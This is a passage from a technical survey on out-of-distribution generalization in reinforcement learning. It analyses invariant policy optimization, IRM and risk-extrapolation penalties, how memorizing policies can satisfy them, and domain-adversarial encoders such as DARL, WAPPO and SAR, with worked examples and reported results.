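Ahuja and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, but only for linear models with bounded weights and a convex loss. The control problem isn't convex even with a single domain, so their proof doesn't cover it. An equilibrium still exists in linear control and in the grid world, because a policy that ignores the distractor or the key color is optimal in every domain there. If every player adopts that policy, none can gain by changing.

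The formal result about fixing $\Phi$ is also limited because it assumes that $\Phi$ is invertible, meaning that one can recover the observation from the features. It therefore doesn't cover a representation that discards color. The informal argument still works for the keys because ignoring color doesn't hurt performance in any domain, but it doesn't work for Colored MNIST, where color improves predictions in both training environments.

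No available method guarantees convergence to an equilibrium in games of this kind. There is also no proof that an IPO policy will do well in new domains, and Sonar and colleagues leave this to future work. For supervised learning, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* finds that in the linear case, IRM's optimal solution fails to recover the best invariant predictor more often than it succeeds. In the non-linear case, IRM can fail catastrophically unless the test data resemble the training data.

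### Linear control with distractors

In the first experiment, the state and the action are each 20 numbers. The observation contains the full state plus a distractor that differs from domain to domain. The controller computes the action by multiplying the observation by a matrix $K$, which is trained to minimize the sum over time of the squared entries of the state and the action. With a distractor of 1,000 numbers, $K$ has 20,400 entries. In this experiment, IPO averages one matrix per domain and uses plain gradient descent instead of PPO.

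Sonar and colleagues compared invariant policy optimization with gradient descent on the pooled cost and with an overparameterized controller, which writes $K$ as the product of two matrices. Together, the two matrices have about ten times as many entries as $K$. Earlier work had found that this factorization makes controllers less dependent on distractors. An oracle that receives only the true state has a cost of 32.1. The table gives the average cost in a new domain over ten seeds (lower is better).

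| Training domains | Gradient descent | Overparameterized | IPO, fixed $\Phi$ | IPO, variable $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7 | 86.2 | 78.8 | 71.3 |
| 3 | 90.0 | 75.3 | 64.8 | 62.7 |
| 4 | 82.6 | 69.4 | 57.7 | 57.8 |
| 5 | 78.6 | 64.5 | 52.3 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 43.2 | 45.3 |

These differences are large compared with the variation between seeds. With two domains, fixed IPO removes 29% of gradient descent's excess cost over the oracle, and with ten it removes 70%. Its advantage over the overparameterized controller is smaller, at 14% and 42% of the excess.

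IPO's advantage also depends on the size of the distractor. With five domains and 100 distractor numbers, the overparameterized controller had a cost of 36.3, lower than fixed IPO (42.5) and variable IPO (38.5). With 2,000 distractor numbers, its cost was 79.1, while fixed IPO's was 59.4.

It is less clear that the invariance constraint produces the gain. Optimality in one domain requires each row of $K$ to satisfy 20 equations, one for each number in the state. Ten domains give 200 equations for 1,020 unknowns, and it would take about 51 domains to single out the controller that ignores the distractor. Many matrices that use the distractor are therefore optimal in all ten training domains. The constraint permits all of them, so the path the players' turn-by-turn updates take among them probably matters as much as the constraint.

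### Colored keys and doors

In the grid-world experiment, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 5×5 grid. It observes the type, color and state of the objects around it as integers. It trains for 120,000 steps on 24 layouts with red keys and 24 with green keys, and is tested on 50 layouts with gray keys. Red is encoded as 0, green as 1 and gray as 5, the color value furthest from both. The reward for reaching the goal after $t$ steps is $1-0.9\,t/250$.

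| Key color | PPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Red (training) | 0.94 ± 0.004 | 0.94 ± 0.003 |
| Green (training) | 0.94 ± 0.005 | 0.94 ± 0.003 |
| Gray (new) | 0.80 ± 0.12 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |

If the agent either finishes at its usual speed or fails completely, the scores on gray keys correspond to success rates of about 85% for PPO and 90% for IPO. With ten seeds, the difference of 0.05 is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference in spread is more convincing, because some PPO runs evidently did much worse than others, while the IPO runs stayed close together.

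The door experiment uses DoorGym, a simulator in which a robot with a hook gripper opens doors of varying size, weight and handle position. The robot trained for 25 million steps on 24 doors with no hinge friction and 8 with a hinge friction of 0.1. Sonar and colleagues then tested it on 100 doors at each of several much higher frictions, using five seeds.

| Hinge friction | PPO, doors opened (%) | IPO, doors opened (%) |
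|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 96.6 ± 2.1 | 99.0 ± 1.3 |
| 1.2 | 94.0 ± 3.6 | 96.0 ± 2.7 |
| 1.3 | 89.8 ± 8.1 | 93.8 ± 5.9 |
| 1.4 | 83.4 ± 12.0 | 87.4 ± 9.8 |
| 1.5 | 78.2 ± 13.7 | 81.0 ± 12.6 |

IPO is ahead in every row, but all the rows come from the same five training runs per method, so they aren't independent evidence. At a friction of 1.5, the lead of 2.8 points is about a third of its standard error.

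The robots' behavior is more interesting than the success rates. All five IPO runs learned to hook the handle. Of the five PPO runs, only one did so consistently, three pushed with the outside of the hook, and one mixed the two techniques. Pushing with the outside works at low friction but is less reliable at high friction. If six of the ten runs would have hooked the handle regardless of method, the chance that all five IPO runs were among those six would be about 2%. Counting the mixed run as hooking raises this to 8%.

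### Whether the game explains the gains

The game was not the only difference between IPO and the baselines. In all three tasks, IPO used a learning rate of 0.0005, half that of the baselines, and Sonar and colleagues report no baseline at the lower rate. For the keys and the doors, IPO also averaged two networks, while PPO used one. Averaging networks can make their behavior on unfamiliar inputs more stable, even if both were trained on the same data. A fairer comparison would be between IPO and two averaged PPO networks trained on the pooled domains at the same learning rate.

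There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that invariance was needed. In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) prove a result for contextual bandits, which are single-step decision problems. If the agent observes every variable relevant to the reward, ordinary training on the pooled environments already gives the policy with the best worst-case performance. Invariance helps when a relevant variable is hidden, like the draft in the cart example. They consider the role and benefits of invariance in earlier work, including IPO, to be unclear.

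Their proof doesn't apply to the keys, because it assumes that every observation possible at test time can also occur in training, and a gray key (color 5) appears only at test time. PPO had no data on how to react to color 5, so its failures there are failures to extrapolate. But the invariance constraint applies only to the training domains, so it doesn't constrain how the policy reacts to color 5 either. The doors are closer to the case where invariance could help, because the robot can't observe friction, but the door results are also the noisiest.

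Later work on IRM gives further reason for caution. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) report that penalty-based IRM methods often fail to beat well-tuned pooled training, partly because they have too few distinct environments and too many parameters. IPO has no penalty term, but each of its experiments with networks used two domains. Results also depend on training details. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023), switching to small batches raised the accuracy of IRM Games on Colored MNIST from 65.7% to 67.7%.

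### Follow-ups and the missing Procgen test

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the three experiments, or a test of IPO on Procgen. Researchers have instead applied the idea to learning from demonstrations. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) seeks an invariant policy for agents that imitate an expert, replacing IRM's classification error with an imitation error. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) applies causal invariance to reward functions inferred from demonstrations, so that an agent trained on the inferred reward still does well when the dynamics change.

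Among methods with Procgen results, LEEP, from *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), is the closest to IPO. It trains four PPO policies on overlapping random samples of the 200 training levels and penalizes each for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns to each action, rather than the average, and rescales the results to sum to one, so an action that only one policy favors can still be chosen. Over five seeds, LEEP had higher test returns than PPO on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same on BigFish. These results are weak evidence for IPO because random samples of levels differ little from each other and LEEP's combination rule serves a different purpose.

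Running IPO itself on Procgen would first require a way to divide the levels into domains. Treating each of the 200 seeds as a domain would mean 200 policies and 200 PPO turns in every round. If one player raised its score for an action by 1, the average would rise by only 0.005, so canceling a spurious cue could take very large scores or very long training. The largest game Sonar and colleagues ran had ten players, all with linear policies.

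## Penalties on gradients and returns, and why a memorizing policy can satisfy them

IPO trains a separate policy for every domain. A penalty-based method trains only one network and computes a number for each domain that measures how far the network is from invariance. Two such penalties come from supervised learning. IRMv1 penalizes a gradient, and risk extrapolation (REx) penalizes differences in error between environments. Both are easy to add to an algorithm like PPO, but an agent that has memorized its training levels can satisfy either one.

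### The gradient penalty

IRMv1 is the practical version of IRM that Arjovsky and colleagues used in their experiments:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\right\|^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the entire predictor, and $w$ is a scalar, fixed at 1, that multiplies its output. If a slightly larger or smaller $w$ would reduce the error in environment $e$, the gradient with respect to $w$ is nonzero, and the objective adds a penalty weighted by $\lambda$.

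A more obvious penalty would be the distance between $w$ and the best $w$ for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues rejected it because it is discontinuous at the solution they wanted, where the features stop using the spurious variable. They also kept $w$ fixed, because otherwise the network could shrink the features and enlarge $w$ by the same factor, bringing their penalty toward zero without changing any prediction.

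In reinforcement learning, the value loss is the closest match, because it is an ordinary squared error. With $G$ for the discounted return that the agent actually gets from a state,

$$R^e=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_e\left[(wV(s)-G)^2\right],\qquad \frac{\partial R^e}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}=\mathbb{E}_e\left[(V(s)-G)\,V(s)\right]$$

Suppose the critic's only input is that the agent is in a desert, and deserts yield an average return of 9 in one domain and 7 in another. After training on equal amounts of data from both, the critic predicts 8. The gradient is $(8-9)\cdot 8=-8$ in the first domain and $(8-7)\cdot 8=8$ in the second. These gradients cancel in the pooled data, but the penalty is the sum of their squares, which is 128.

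For the policy, $w$ can multiply the action scores $z_a(s)$ before the softmax. The gradient of the expected return $J^e$ is then

$$\frac{\partial J^e}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\propto\ \mathbb{E}_e\left[A(s,a)\Big(z_a(s)-\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,z_b(s)\Big)\right]$$

The penalty differs from zero when making the policy more or less deterministic would increase its return in domain $e$. This is a weak test because if a policy takes one action almost every time, rescaling the scores hardly changes its behavior, so the penalty is close to zero even when the action is wrong.

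Choosing an action also requires less information about a cue's reliability than predicting a label's probability does. Suppose the returns of 9 and 7 arise because the pit is on square 3 in 90% of the first domain's deserts and 70% of the second's. An agent that sees only the background and its own position should jump from square 2 in both domains, so the same policy is optimal even though the background is less reliable in the second. A classifier on Colored MNIST has to output a probability, which should differ between a cue that is 80% reliable and one that is 90% reliable. A constraint on actions therefore can't detect a change in a cue's reliability that leaves the best action the same, but a penalty on the value loss can.

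### Risk extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed making the errors themselves equal. The simpler version, V-REx, minimizes

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\left(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\right)$$

MM-REx instead minimizes the worst weighted sum of the errors. The weights must add up to 1, but each can be as low as $\lambda_{\min}$, which may be negative:

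$$(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e(\theta)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(\theta)$$

With errors of 0.1 and 0.2 and $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the weights are −1 and 2, and the weighted sum is 0.3. This prepares the model for a test environment that differs from the worse training environment as much as the two training environments differ from each other.

On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy, slightly above IRM's 66.9%, but both results depended on settings tuned on the test environment. When Krueger and colleagues used the version in the DomainBed benchmark suite and selected models using only training domains, V-REx scored 52.1%, IRM 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. Anyone who adds such a penalty on Procgen faces the same problem, because choosing $\beta$ by the score on unseen levels would make that score a biased measure of generalization.

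Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, replaced the variance in the V-REx penalty with its square root because the original penalty lacked theoretical support. With two environments whose errors differ by $\delta$, the penalty becomes $\delta/2$ instead of $\delta^2/4$, so its gradient with respect to $\delta$ stays constant as $\delta$ shrinks.

Krueger and colleagues also tried V-REx on simulated robots. They replaced the state $s$ with the observation

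$$o=(s+\epsilon,\ \eta s')$$

where $\epsilon$ is noise and $s'$ is a clean copy of one or two entries of the state. The scale $\eta$ was 1 and 2 in the two training domains and 3 at test. The copy is more informative than the noisy state, but a reading of 6 means 6 in the first domain, 3 in the second and 2 at test. The agent learned with Soft Actor-Critic, another actor-critic algorithm, and with an extra network that predicted the next three rewards from the next three actions. After tuning the penalties on a cart-pole task, they ran each method ten times on a walking task and a finger-spinning task. V-REx did better than both IRM and unpenalized training.

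The experiment was favorable to the method in two ways. The domains differed only in the scale of a distractor, so the same return was achievable in all of them. The copy was also misleading mainly as a clue to the next rewards, and predicting those is a supervised problem. The result therefore provides little evidence about equalizing returns across game levels, which would mean maximizing

$$\sum_e J^e(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\left(J^1(\pi),\dots,J^m(\pi)\right)$$

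### The memorizing policy

Suppose each training level is its own environment, and no image can appear in two levels. Let $O_\ell$ be the set of images that can appear in level $\ell$, and let $\pi^*_\ell$ be the best policy for that level alone. The agent can combine these policies into one:

$$\pi_{\text{mem}}(o)=\pi^*_\ell(o)\quad\text{for } o\in O_\ell$$

By construction, $J^\ell(\pi_{\text{mem}})=\max_\pi J^\ell(\pi)$ for every training level. No other policy does better in any of them, so $\pi_{\text{mem}}$ meets IPO's constraint. It also maximizes the total return, so a policy that has learned the real task can match it but can't beat it. The gradient penalty doesn't penalize $\pi_{\text{mem}}$ either, because the gradient is zero at a maximum.

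Two levels of the toy game with the pits show how the penalties differ. The pit is on square 3 in the desert level and square 4 in the forest level. The last column gives the average return after swapping the backgrounds.

| Policy | Desert | Forest | Variance | Optimal in both, given its features? | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps when the pit is next | 10 | 10 | 0 | Yes | 10 |
| One routine per background | 10 | 10 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
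| Sees only its position, always jumps from square 2 | 10 | 0 | 25 | No | 5 |
| Sees only its position, jumps from square 2 half the time, otherwise from square 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | No | 5 |

The variance penalty rules out only the third policy, and the IRM constraint rules out the third and fourth. Both allow the second, which does worst when the backgrounds change.

The definition of IRM already contains this gap. For the usual losses, IRM requires features to have the same relationship to the target across environments only at feature values that the environments share. If they share none, any features meet the requirement. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a predictor with zero error in every environment is automatically invariant.

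Memorization can also satisfy these penalties in practice. Krueger and colleagues trained a network on Colored MNIST with no penalty in the loss, and both the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties still fell toward zero as the network memorized the training images. The timing of a penalty therefore matters, because a strong one at the start pushes the network toward a constant prediction, and one that comes after memorization has little effect. Krueger and colleagues suggest increasing the penalty when the gap between training and validation accuracy starts to grow. In a game with 200 levels, there may be no single right moment, because the agent can memorize some levels long before others.

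### Pooling levels into domains

Sonar and colleagues define a domain as a distribution over many layouts, which makes the objection weaker. The return in domain $d$ is then an average over its levels:

$$J^d(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\ell\sim\mathcal D^d}\left[J^\ell(\pi)\right]$$

Suppose one domain holds 100 desert levels and the other 100 forest levels, and in each the pit is on squares 3, 4 and 5 equally often. A policy with one routine per background now averages 3.3, while a policy that looks for the pit averages 10. A memorizing agent must tell many individual levels apart to match that average, for example by their pebbles.

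Pooling loosens the constraint, because a policy that is optimal in every level is also optimal on any average of them, but it makes memorizing harder. If the agent kept drawing new levels from $\mathcal D^d$, memorizing would eventually stop helping. A fixed set of 100 levels per domain is far too small for this, since CoinRun agents overfit even with thousands.

Pooling also lets the agent use a different rule in each domain. It could learn one way of spotting pits in deserts and another in forests, and both might fail against a night sky. Mixing the backgrounds would help only if the best action for a background changed between domains. For example, if the desert pit is on square 3 in 90% of one domain's levels but on square 4 in 70% of the other's, no policy based on background and position alone is optimal in both.

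### Levels with different achievable returns

Equalizing returns causes another problem when some levels offer more reward than others. Suppose one level has 10 pieces of fruit and another has 4, each worth 1 point. Perfect play earns 14 in total, and the variance of the two returns is 9. With $\beta=1$, the REx objective is $14-9=5$. If the agent leaves four pieces in the first level, the returns are 6 and 4 and the objective rises to $10-1=9$. Any $\beta$ above 1/3 rewards the agent for leaving fruit behind, even though no spurious feature is involved. The IRM constraint doesn't have this problem, since perfect play is optimal in both levels.

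Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which arises because REx can't distinguish a poorly learned domain from one that is inherently harder. They tested it on a regression problem with a variable $X_1$ that causes the target $Y$ and a variable $X_2$ that $Y$ causes. When the noise in $Y$ differed between domains, a model based on $X_1$ had unequal errors. To equalize them, the model had to infer $Y$ from $X_2$, the feature REx was supposed to remove. In one version, the squared error in the weights on the non-causal variables was 19.2 for REx and 0.10 for IRM.

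A natural remedy is to equalize how far each level's return falls short of the best achievable return. That requires knowing the best return for every level, and a memorizing policy still satisfies the penalty because its shortfall is zero on all of them. Krueger and colleagues tried subtracting a baseline for each domain's noise in their regression problem, but it didn't work.

A penalty on the variance of returns across levels can also mostly reflect luck. For example, if an agent wins every level with probability 1/2 and a win gives a reward of 10, its expected return is 5 on every level. But with one episode per level, the measured returns are 0s and 10s, with a variance of about 25.

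### Theorems on the limits of IRM

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* analyzes a classifier whose input mixes invariant features with $d_e$ environmental ones. The means of the environmental features depend on the label and the environment. In the linear case, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor only if the number of training environments $E$ is greater than $d_e$. Otherwise, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the IRM constraint and has lower error than the best invariant predictor.

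For example, suppose two environmental features average (3, 1) for positive labels in one training environment and (1, 3) in another, with the signs reversed for negative labels and equal noise in both. Their sum averages 4 for positive labels in both environments, so it looks invariant. In a new environment where the positive-label averages are (−3, −1), the sum averages −4 and predicts the wrong label. A third training environment with averages of (1, 1) would show that the sum is not invariant, because it would average 2 there.

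Adding more environments isn't enough in the non-linear case. The proof constructs a predictor that does not use environmental features near the training environments but uses them everywhere else. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as $d_e$ grows. In new environments far enough away, it behaves almost exactly like a predictor trained the ordinary way, and if the correlations reverse there, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. Similar results hold for REx-type penalties.

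Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a different failure that affects IRMv1 even with unlimited data. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for color. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. Color matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time at test. The table gives the squared-error loss, where "linear IRM" is the limit of IRMv1 as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

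| Method | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Linear IRM relies on color even more than ordinary training does. The gradient condition requires only that rescaling the entire output would not help, and some predictors that use color meet it. Linear IRM leads to the same predictor no matter how many training environments are added, as long as color matches the label more than 72% of the time in each new one. In experiments with neural networks, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss on this version of the task.

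Small sampling errors can also remove the invariant solution. In another example, Kamath and colleagues shifted the error rates of the two bits by at most 0.005, and linear IRM's solution changed from a useful invariant predictor to one that always predicts zero.

Some of these results apply to reinforcement learning better than others. The proofs assume a fixed data distribution for each environment, whereas an agent's policy determines which states it visits. The result on how many environments are needed also assumes linear features and normally distributed noise, so it doesn't give a minimum number of domains for Procgen. The non-linear construction is easier to transfer because it mainly needs a network that can tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, as the memorizing policy does with levels. Both arguments show that a bad solution exists, but not that training will find it.

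The two-bit failure matters more for critics than for policies. The three predictors in the table give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in confidence, so a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action would behave the same with any of them. But a critic's numerical errors would distort the advantages.

Kamath and colleagues also studied when invariance across training environments extends to new ones. With finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two training environments are enough for full IRM if the probabilities are analytic (a strong form of smoothness) in the environment's parameters. If the probabilities are only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough. Procgen seeds meet neither condition, because neighboring seeds can produce unrelated levels.

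### Testing for invariance in contextual bandits

Saengkyongam and colleagues test for invariance directly instead of penalizing its absence. In their main example of a contextual bandit, a hidden variable $U$ affects the reward, and there are two observed variables:

$$X^1=\gamma_e U+\text{noise},\qquad X^2=\alpha_e+\text{noise}$$

$X^1$ contains information about $U$, but if $\gamma_e$ is 1 in training and −1 at test, a policy that uses $X^1$ will choose badly. $X^2$ has a stable relationship with the reward for each action.

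The algorithm starts from recorded data and goes through every subset $S$ of the observed variables:

1. Resample the data to imitate a policy that uses only $S$. This step is necessary because the original policy may have used $X^1$, in which case its choices would make rewards differ between environments even for the same $X^2$.
2. Predict the reward from $S$ using the pooled data, and test whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment.
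3. If $S$ passes, estimate the best policy that uses only $S$.

The algorithm returns the policy with the highest estimated reward, or nothing if every subset fails the test. In simulations with up to 81,000 observations, the test accepted the subset containing only $X^2$ at a high rate and rejected the other subsets more often as the number of observations grew.

The main theorem shows that the best invariant policy has the highest worst-case expected reward of all policies if the possible environments include ones that break the link between $U$ and variables like $X^1$, and some further conditions hold. Even without that assumption about the environments, it does at least as well in every environment as a policy that always takes the same action. The evidence on regret, the shortfall from the best policy for each environment, comes from a simulation. As test environments moved further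 from the training ones, the worst-case regret of the policy based on $X^2$ stayed bounded, while that of the policy using both variables did not.

These guarantees require that every environment can produce every combination of observed values. That rules out the memorizing policy, because no observation can then identify the environment. Procgen levels violate this requirement whenever an image identifies its level. The search is also impractical for images. A Procgen frame contains 12,288 color values, so there are $2^{12{,}288}$ subsets to test, and the same pixel can represent different things in different frames.

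## Training the encoder against a domain classifier

The penalties on gradients and returns still allow memorization because neither depends on what the features contain. Adversarial methods train the encoder to produce features from which a second network, the domain classifier, can't predict the domain. If no classifier can do better than chance, a policy that receives only these features can't keep a separate routine for each domain.

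### The gradient reversal layer

The technique comes from image classification. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted to train on labeled images from one domain and then classify images from another, for which they had no labels. Their network has an encoder with weights $\theta_f$, a label predictor with weights $\theta_y$ and a domain classifier with weights $\theta_d$. With $L_y$ for the label loss, $L_d$ for the classifier's loss and $\mu$ for the learning rate, each training step makes three updates:

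$$\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_f}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_f}\right),\qquad \theta_y\leftarrow\theta_y-\mu\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_y},\qquad \theta_d\leftarrow\theta_d-\mu\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_d}$$

The classifier moves to reduce its own loss. Because of the minus sign in front of $\lambda$, the encoder moves to increase it.

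A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the classifier produces these updates in ordinary deep learning software. The layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the classifier's gradient by $-\lambda$ before it reaches the encoder on the backward pass. A single backward pass therefore trains all three parts.

In one test, the network learned from labeled handwritten digits and had to read digits blended into color photographs. Gradient reversal raised its accuracy from 57.5% to 81.5%, compared with 98.9% for a network trained on labeled examples of the blended digits. The method failed when the network had to read photographs of house numbers instead.

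### One update with two domains

Suppose an encoder for the toy game with the pits has a single feature $f=ub$, where $b$ is 1 in the desert and −1 in the forest, and $u$ is a weight. The classifier gives the desert a probability of $\sigma(wf)$, with $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. If $u$ and $w$ both start at 1, the classifier gives the correct background a probability of $q=\sigma(1)=0.73$. Its loss is $-\ln q=0.31$, and the gradients are

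$$\frac{\partial L_D}{\partial w}=-u(1-q)=-0.27,\qquad \frac{\partial L_D}{\partial u}=-w(1-q)=-0.27$$

With a learning rate of 1, chosen to make the changes easy to see, $w$ rises to 1.27. Without the reversal layer, $u$ would also rise to 1.27, making the backgrounds easier to tell apart. With the layer and $\lambda=1$, $u$ falls to 0.73. If using the background also reduced the critic's loss, with a gradient of −0.1, $u$ would fall only to 0.83.

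Repeating the update without a critic shows why adversarial training can be unstable.

| Updates | Encoder weight $u$ | Classifier weight $w$ | Probability given to the correct background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.27 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.48 | 0.63 |
| 3 | −0.17 | 1.61 | 0.43 |
| 4 | −1.08 | 1.52 | 0.16 |
| 6 | −2.85 | −1.29 | 0.98 |

The encoder's weight on the background overshoots zero. After four updates the classifier is usually wrong, but another network could still recover the background perfectly by flipping the feature's sign, so a high classifier loss doesn't prove that the information is gone. Two updates later the classifier's weight has changed sign too, and the feature depends on the background almost three times as strongly as it did at the start. Smaller steps would limit this growth, but the weights would still circle around zero.

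One alternative is to train the encoder to make the classifier's probabilities equal, instead of maximizing the classifier's loss. The best value of $u$ is then zero for any classifier with a nonzero weight, so training doesn't push $u$ past zero.

The circling may also be useful. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies gradient reversal to robot policies that take camera images and a spoken or written instruction but tend to act on visual shortcuts and neglect the instruction. Making two data sources completely indistinguishable proved very difficult, but continually shifting the misleading visual features during training was enough to make the policy rely on the instruction, presumably because a cue is of little use when its meaning keeps changing.

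### How DARL trains its encoder

DARL adds gradient reversal to Soft Actor-Critic with randomly cropped images. The encoder turns each observation into 50 numbers. The domain classifier has one hidden layer of 100 units and four outputs, one for each training background. For a frame $s$ with background $y$, its loss is

$$L_D(s,y)=-\ln P_D\left(y\mid E_\theta(s)\right)$$

and the total loss for the encoder, critic and classifier is

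$$L=L_Q+\beta L_D$$

where $L_Q$ is the critic's squared error and $\beta$ is a constant. Because of the reversal layer, the gradient that reaches the encoder is that of $L_Q-\beta\lambda L_D$. Li and colleagues don't report the value of $\beta$, which makes it hard to judge how strong the adversarial pressure was.

They increase $\lambda$ over the first million environment steps, using the same curve as Ganin and Lempitsky:

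$$\lambda=\frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}}-1,\qquad p=\min\left(\frac{\text{step}}{10^6},1\right)$$

The weight on the classifier's gradient is 0 at the start, 0.46 after 100,000 steps and 0.99 after 500,000. An untrained classifier makes near-random predictions, so its gradients are noisy, and the slow start keeps them from disturbing the encoder.

The policy uses the same 50 features, but its gradient stops before the encoder. The encoder therefore learns features that help the critic predict future reward without revealing the background. This suits a robot in front of a wallpaper, because its future reward doesn't depend on the wallpaper. In a game with levels of different lengths, future reward depends on the level, so the critic's loss would add level information to the features while a level classifier's loss removed it. The policy's loss would not affect the result.

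### Results on still and moving backgrounds

Li and colleagues trained agents on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which simulates bodies such as a walker and a running cheetah, using three seeds. They compared DARL with methods including DrQ, which averages the critic's values over several augmented copies of an image, and Soft Actor-Critic with the same random crops. DARL had the highest returns on the two test backgrounds in all four tasks, and in some it also did better in training. It took 23.4 seconds per training episode, against 20.4 for Soft Actor-Critic alone.

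DARL had an advantage because it was the only method that used the background labels. The DBC baseline also ran with a tenth of its original replay memory, and Li and colleagues could not get good results from it on some tasks.

They then tested the trained agents, without further training, in front of moving backgrounds, including colored balls and a film of a car driving. On the cheetah task, return fell by 74.1% for Soft Actor-Critic and 23.5% for DARL. Each figure is for the background whose features were furthest from that agent's training features, so the two may come from different videos. Still, DARL had never seen a moving background, and its smaller drop fits what the method is supposed to do.

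Li and colleagues also tried the equal-probabilities objective in place of gradient reversal. It gave slightly lower test returns and varied slightly more between runs. It took 30.3 seconds per episode because the encoder and the classifier need separate backward passes.

### WAPPO: aligning with a target domain seen in training

An ordinary domain classifier gives the encoder little useful training signal when the domains are easy to separate. Suppose a feature is always 0 in one domain and always 5 in the other. If the encoder moved the 5 closer, to 1, a good classifier would still separate the domains perfectly, so its loss would barely change. The Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match the other, would fall from 5 to 1.

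Roy and Konidaris (2020), in *Visual Transfer for Reinforcement Learning via Wasserstein Domain Confusion*, used this distance in an algorithm called WAPPO. A network $f$, whose weights stay within fixed limits so that its output can't change too steeply, estimates the distance between the features of a source domain $P_s$ and a target domain $P_t$:

$$W(P_s,P_t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_s}\left[f(h_\theta(x))\right]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_t}\left[f(h_\theta(x))\right]$$

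Here $h_\theta$ is the encoder. The network $f$ takes five steps to increase this difference for every step the encoder takes to reduce both the difference and the PPO loss. The paper's pseudocode gives the encoder's term the opposite sign, which would drive the domains apart. This is probably a printing error, because the paper's plots show the features moving together.

Unlike DARL, WAPPO needs images from the target domain during training. It gets no rewards from that domain, and the images don't have to be paired with source images.

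Roy and Konidaris tested WAPPO on altered versions of all 16 Procgen games in which domains differ only in their images. They ran five trials per game in easy mode and three in hard mode, each with one source and one target domain. They compared WAPPO with PPO, with a method that minimizes the Euclidean distance between features, and with one that repaints target images in the style of the source. WAPPO had the highest target returns in 14 of the 16 games in easy mode and 12 in hard mode. It did worse than PPO in hard-mode Maze, where the domains differ little visually.

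These results show that alignment can help an agent handle new artwork if it sees that artwork during training. They aren't comparable with standard Procgen test scores, where the agent sees no test images in training and the new levels also have new layouts.

### Adversaries that change the style instead

Another group of methods needs no domain labels. An adversary alters the appearance of the training data so as to change the agent's actions, and the agent learns to act the same anyway. Lee, Ahn and Park (2022), in *Style-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to the encoder's feature maps $z$, each channel of which is a grid of numbers. The mean $\mu(z)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(z)$ of a channel often reflect color and texture, so their method, SAR, replaces them with values chosen by a generator network:

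$$z_{\text{adv}}=\gamma_{\text{adv}}(z)\,\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}+\beta_{\text{adv}}(z)$$

The generator learns to increase the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities for $z$ and $z_{\text{adv}}$, and the policy learns to reduce it. The method assumes that these statistics contain nothing the policy needs, which is doubtful in a game like Heist, where the color of a key matters.

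On eight Procgen games, with three runs of 100 million steps each, SAR had an average rank of 2.9 among eight methods, compared with 3.1 for UCB-DrAC and 4.9 for PPO. But Lee and colleagues tuned SAR's two main constants separately for groups of games, while each baseline used one setting for all games. In StarPilot, removing the adversarial loss lowered SAR's score from 28.9 to 27.4, well within the standard deviation of 4.6 between runs. SAR also did badly on some control tasks without distractions. For example, it scored 177 at reaching for a target, while the best baseline scored 960.

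*Adversarial Style Transfer for Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) modifies the images themselves. It clusters them by their visual features, and a generator then redraws an image from one cluster in the style of another to change the policy's actions as much as possible.

### What identical feature distributions rule out

The main weakness of aligning features is that levels differ in the situations they contain, as well as in how they look. In the larger version of the toy game, jumping is right in 25% of frames from short levels, which last 4 actions, and in 10% of frames from long levels, which last 10. If the features had exactly the same distribution in both kinds of level, any policy based on them would jump equally often in both.

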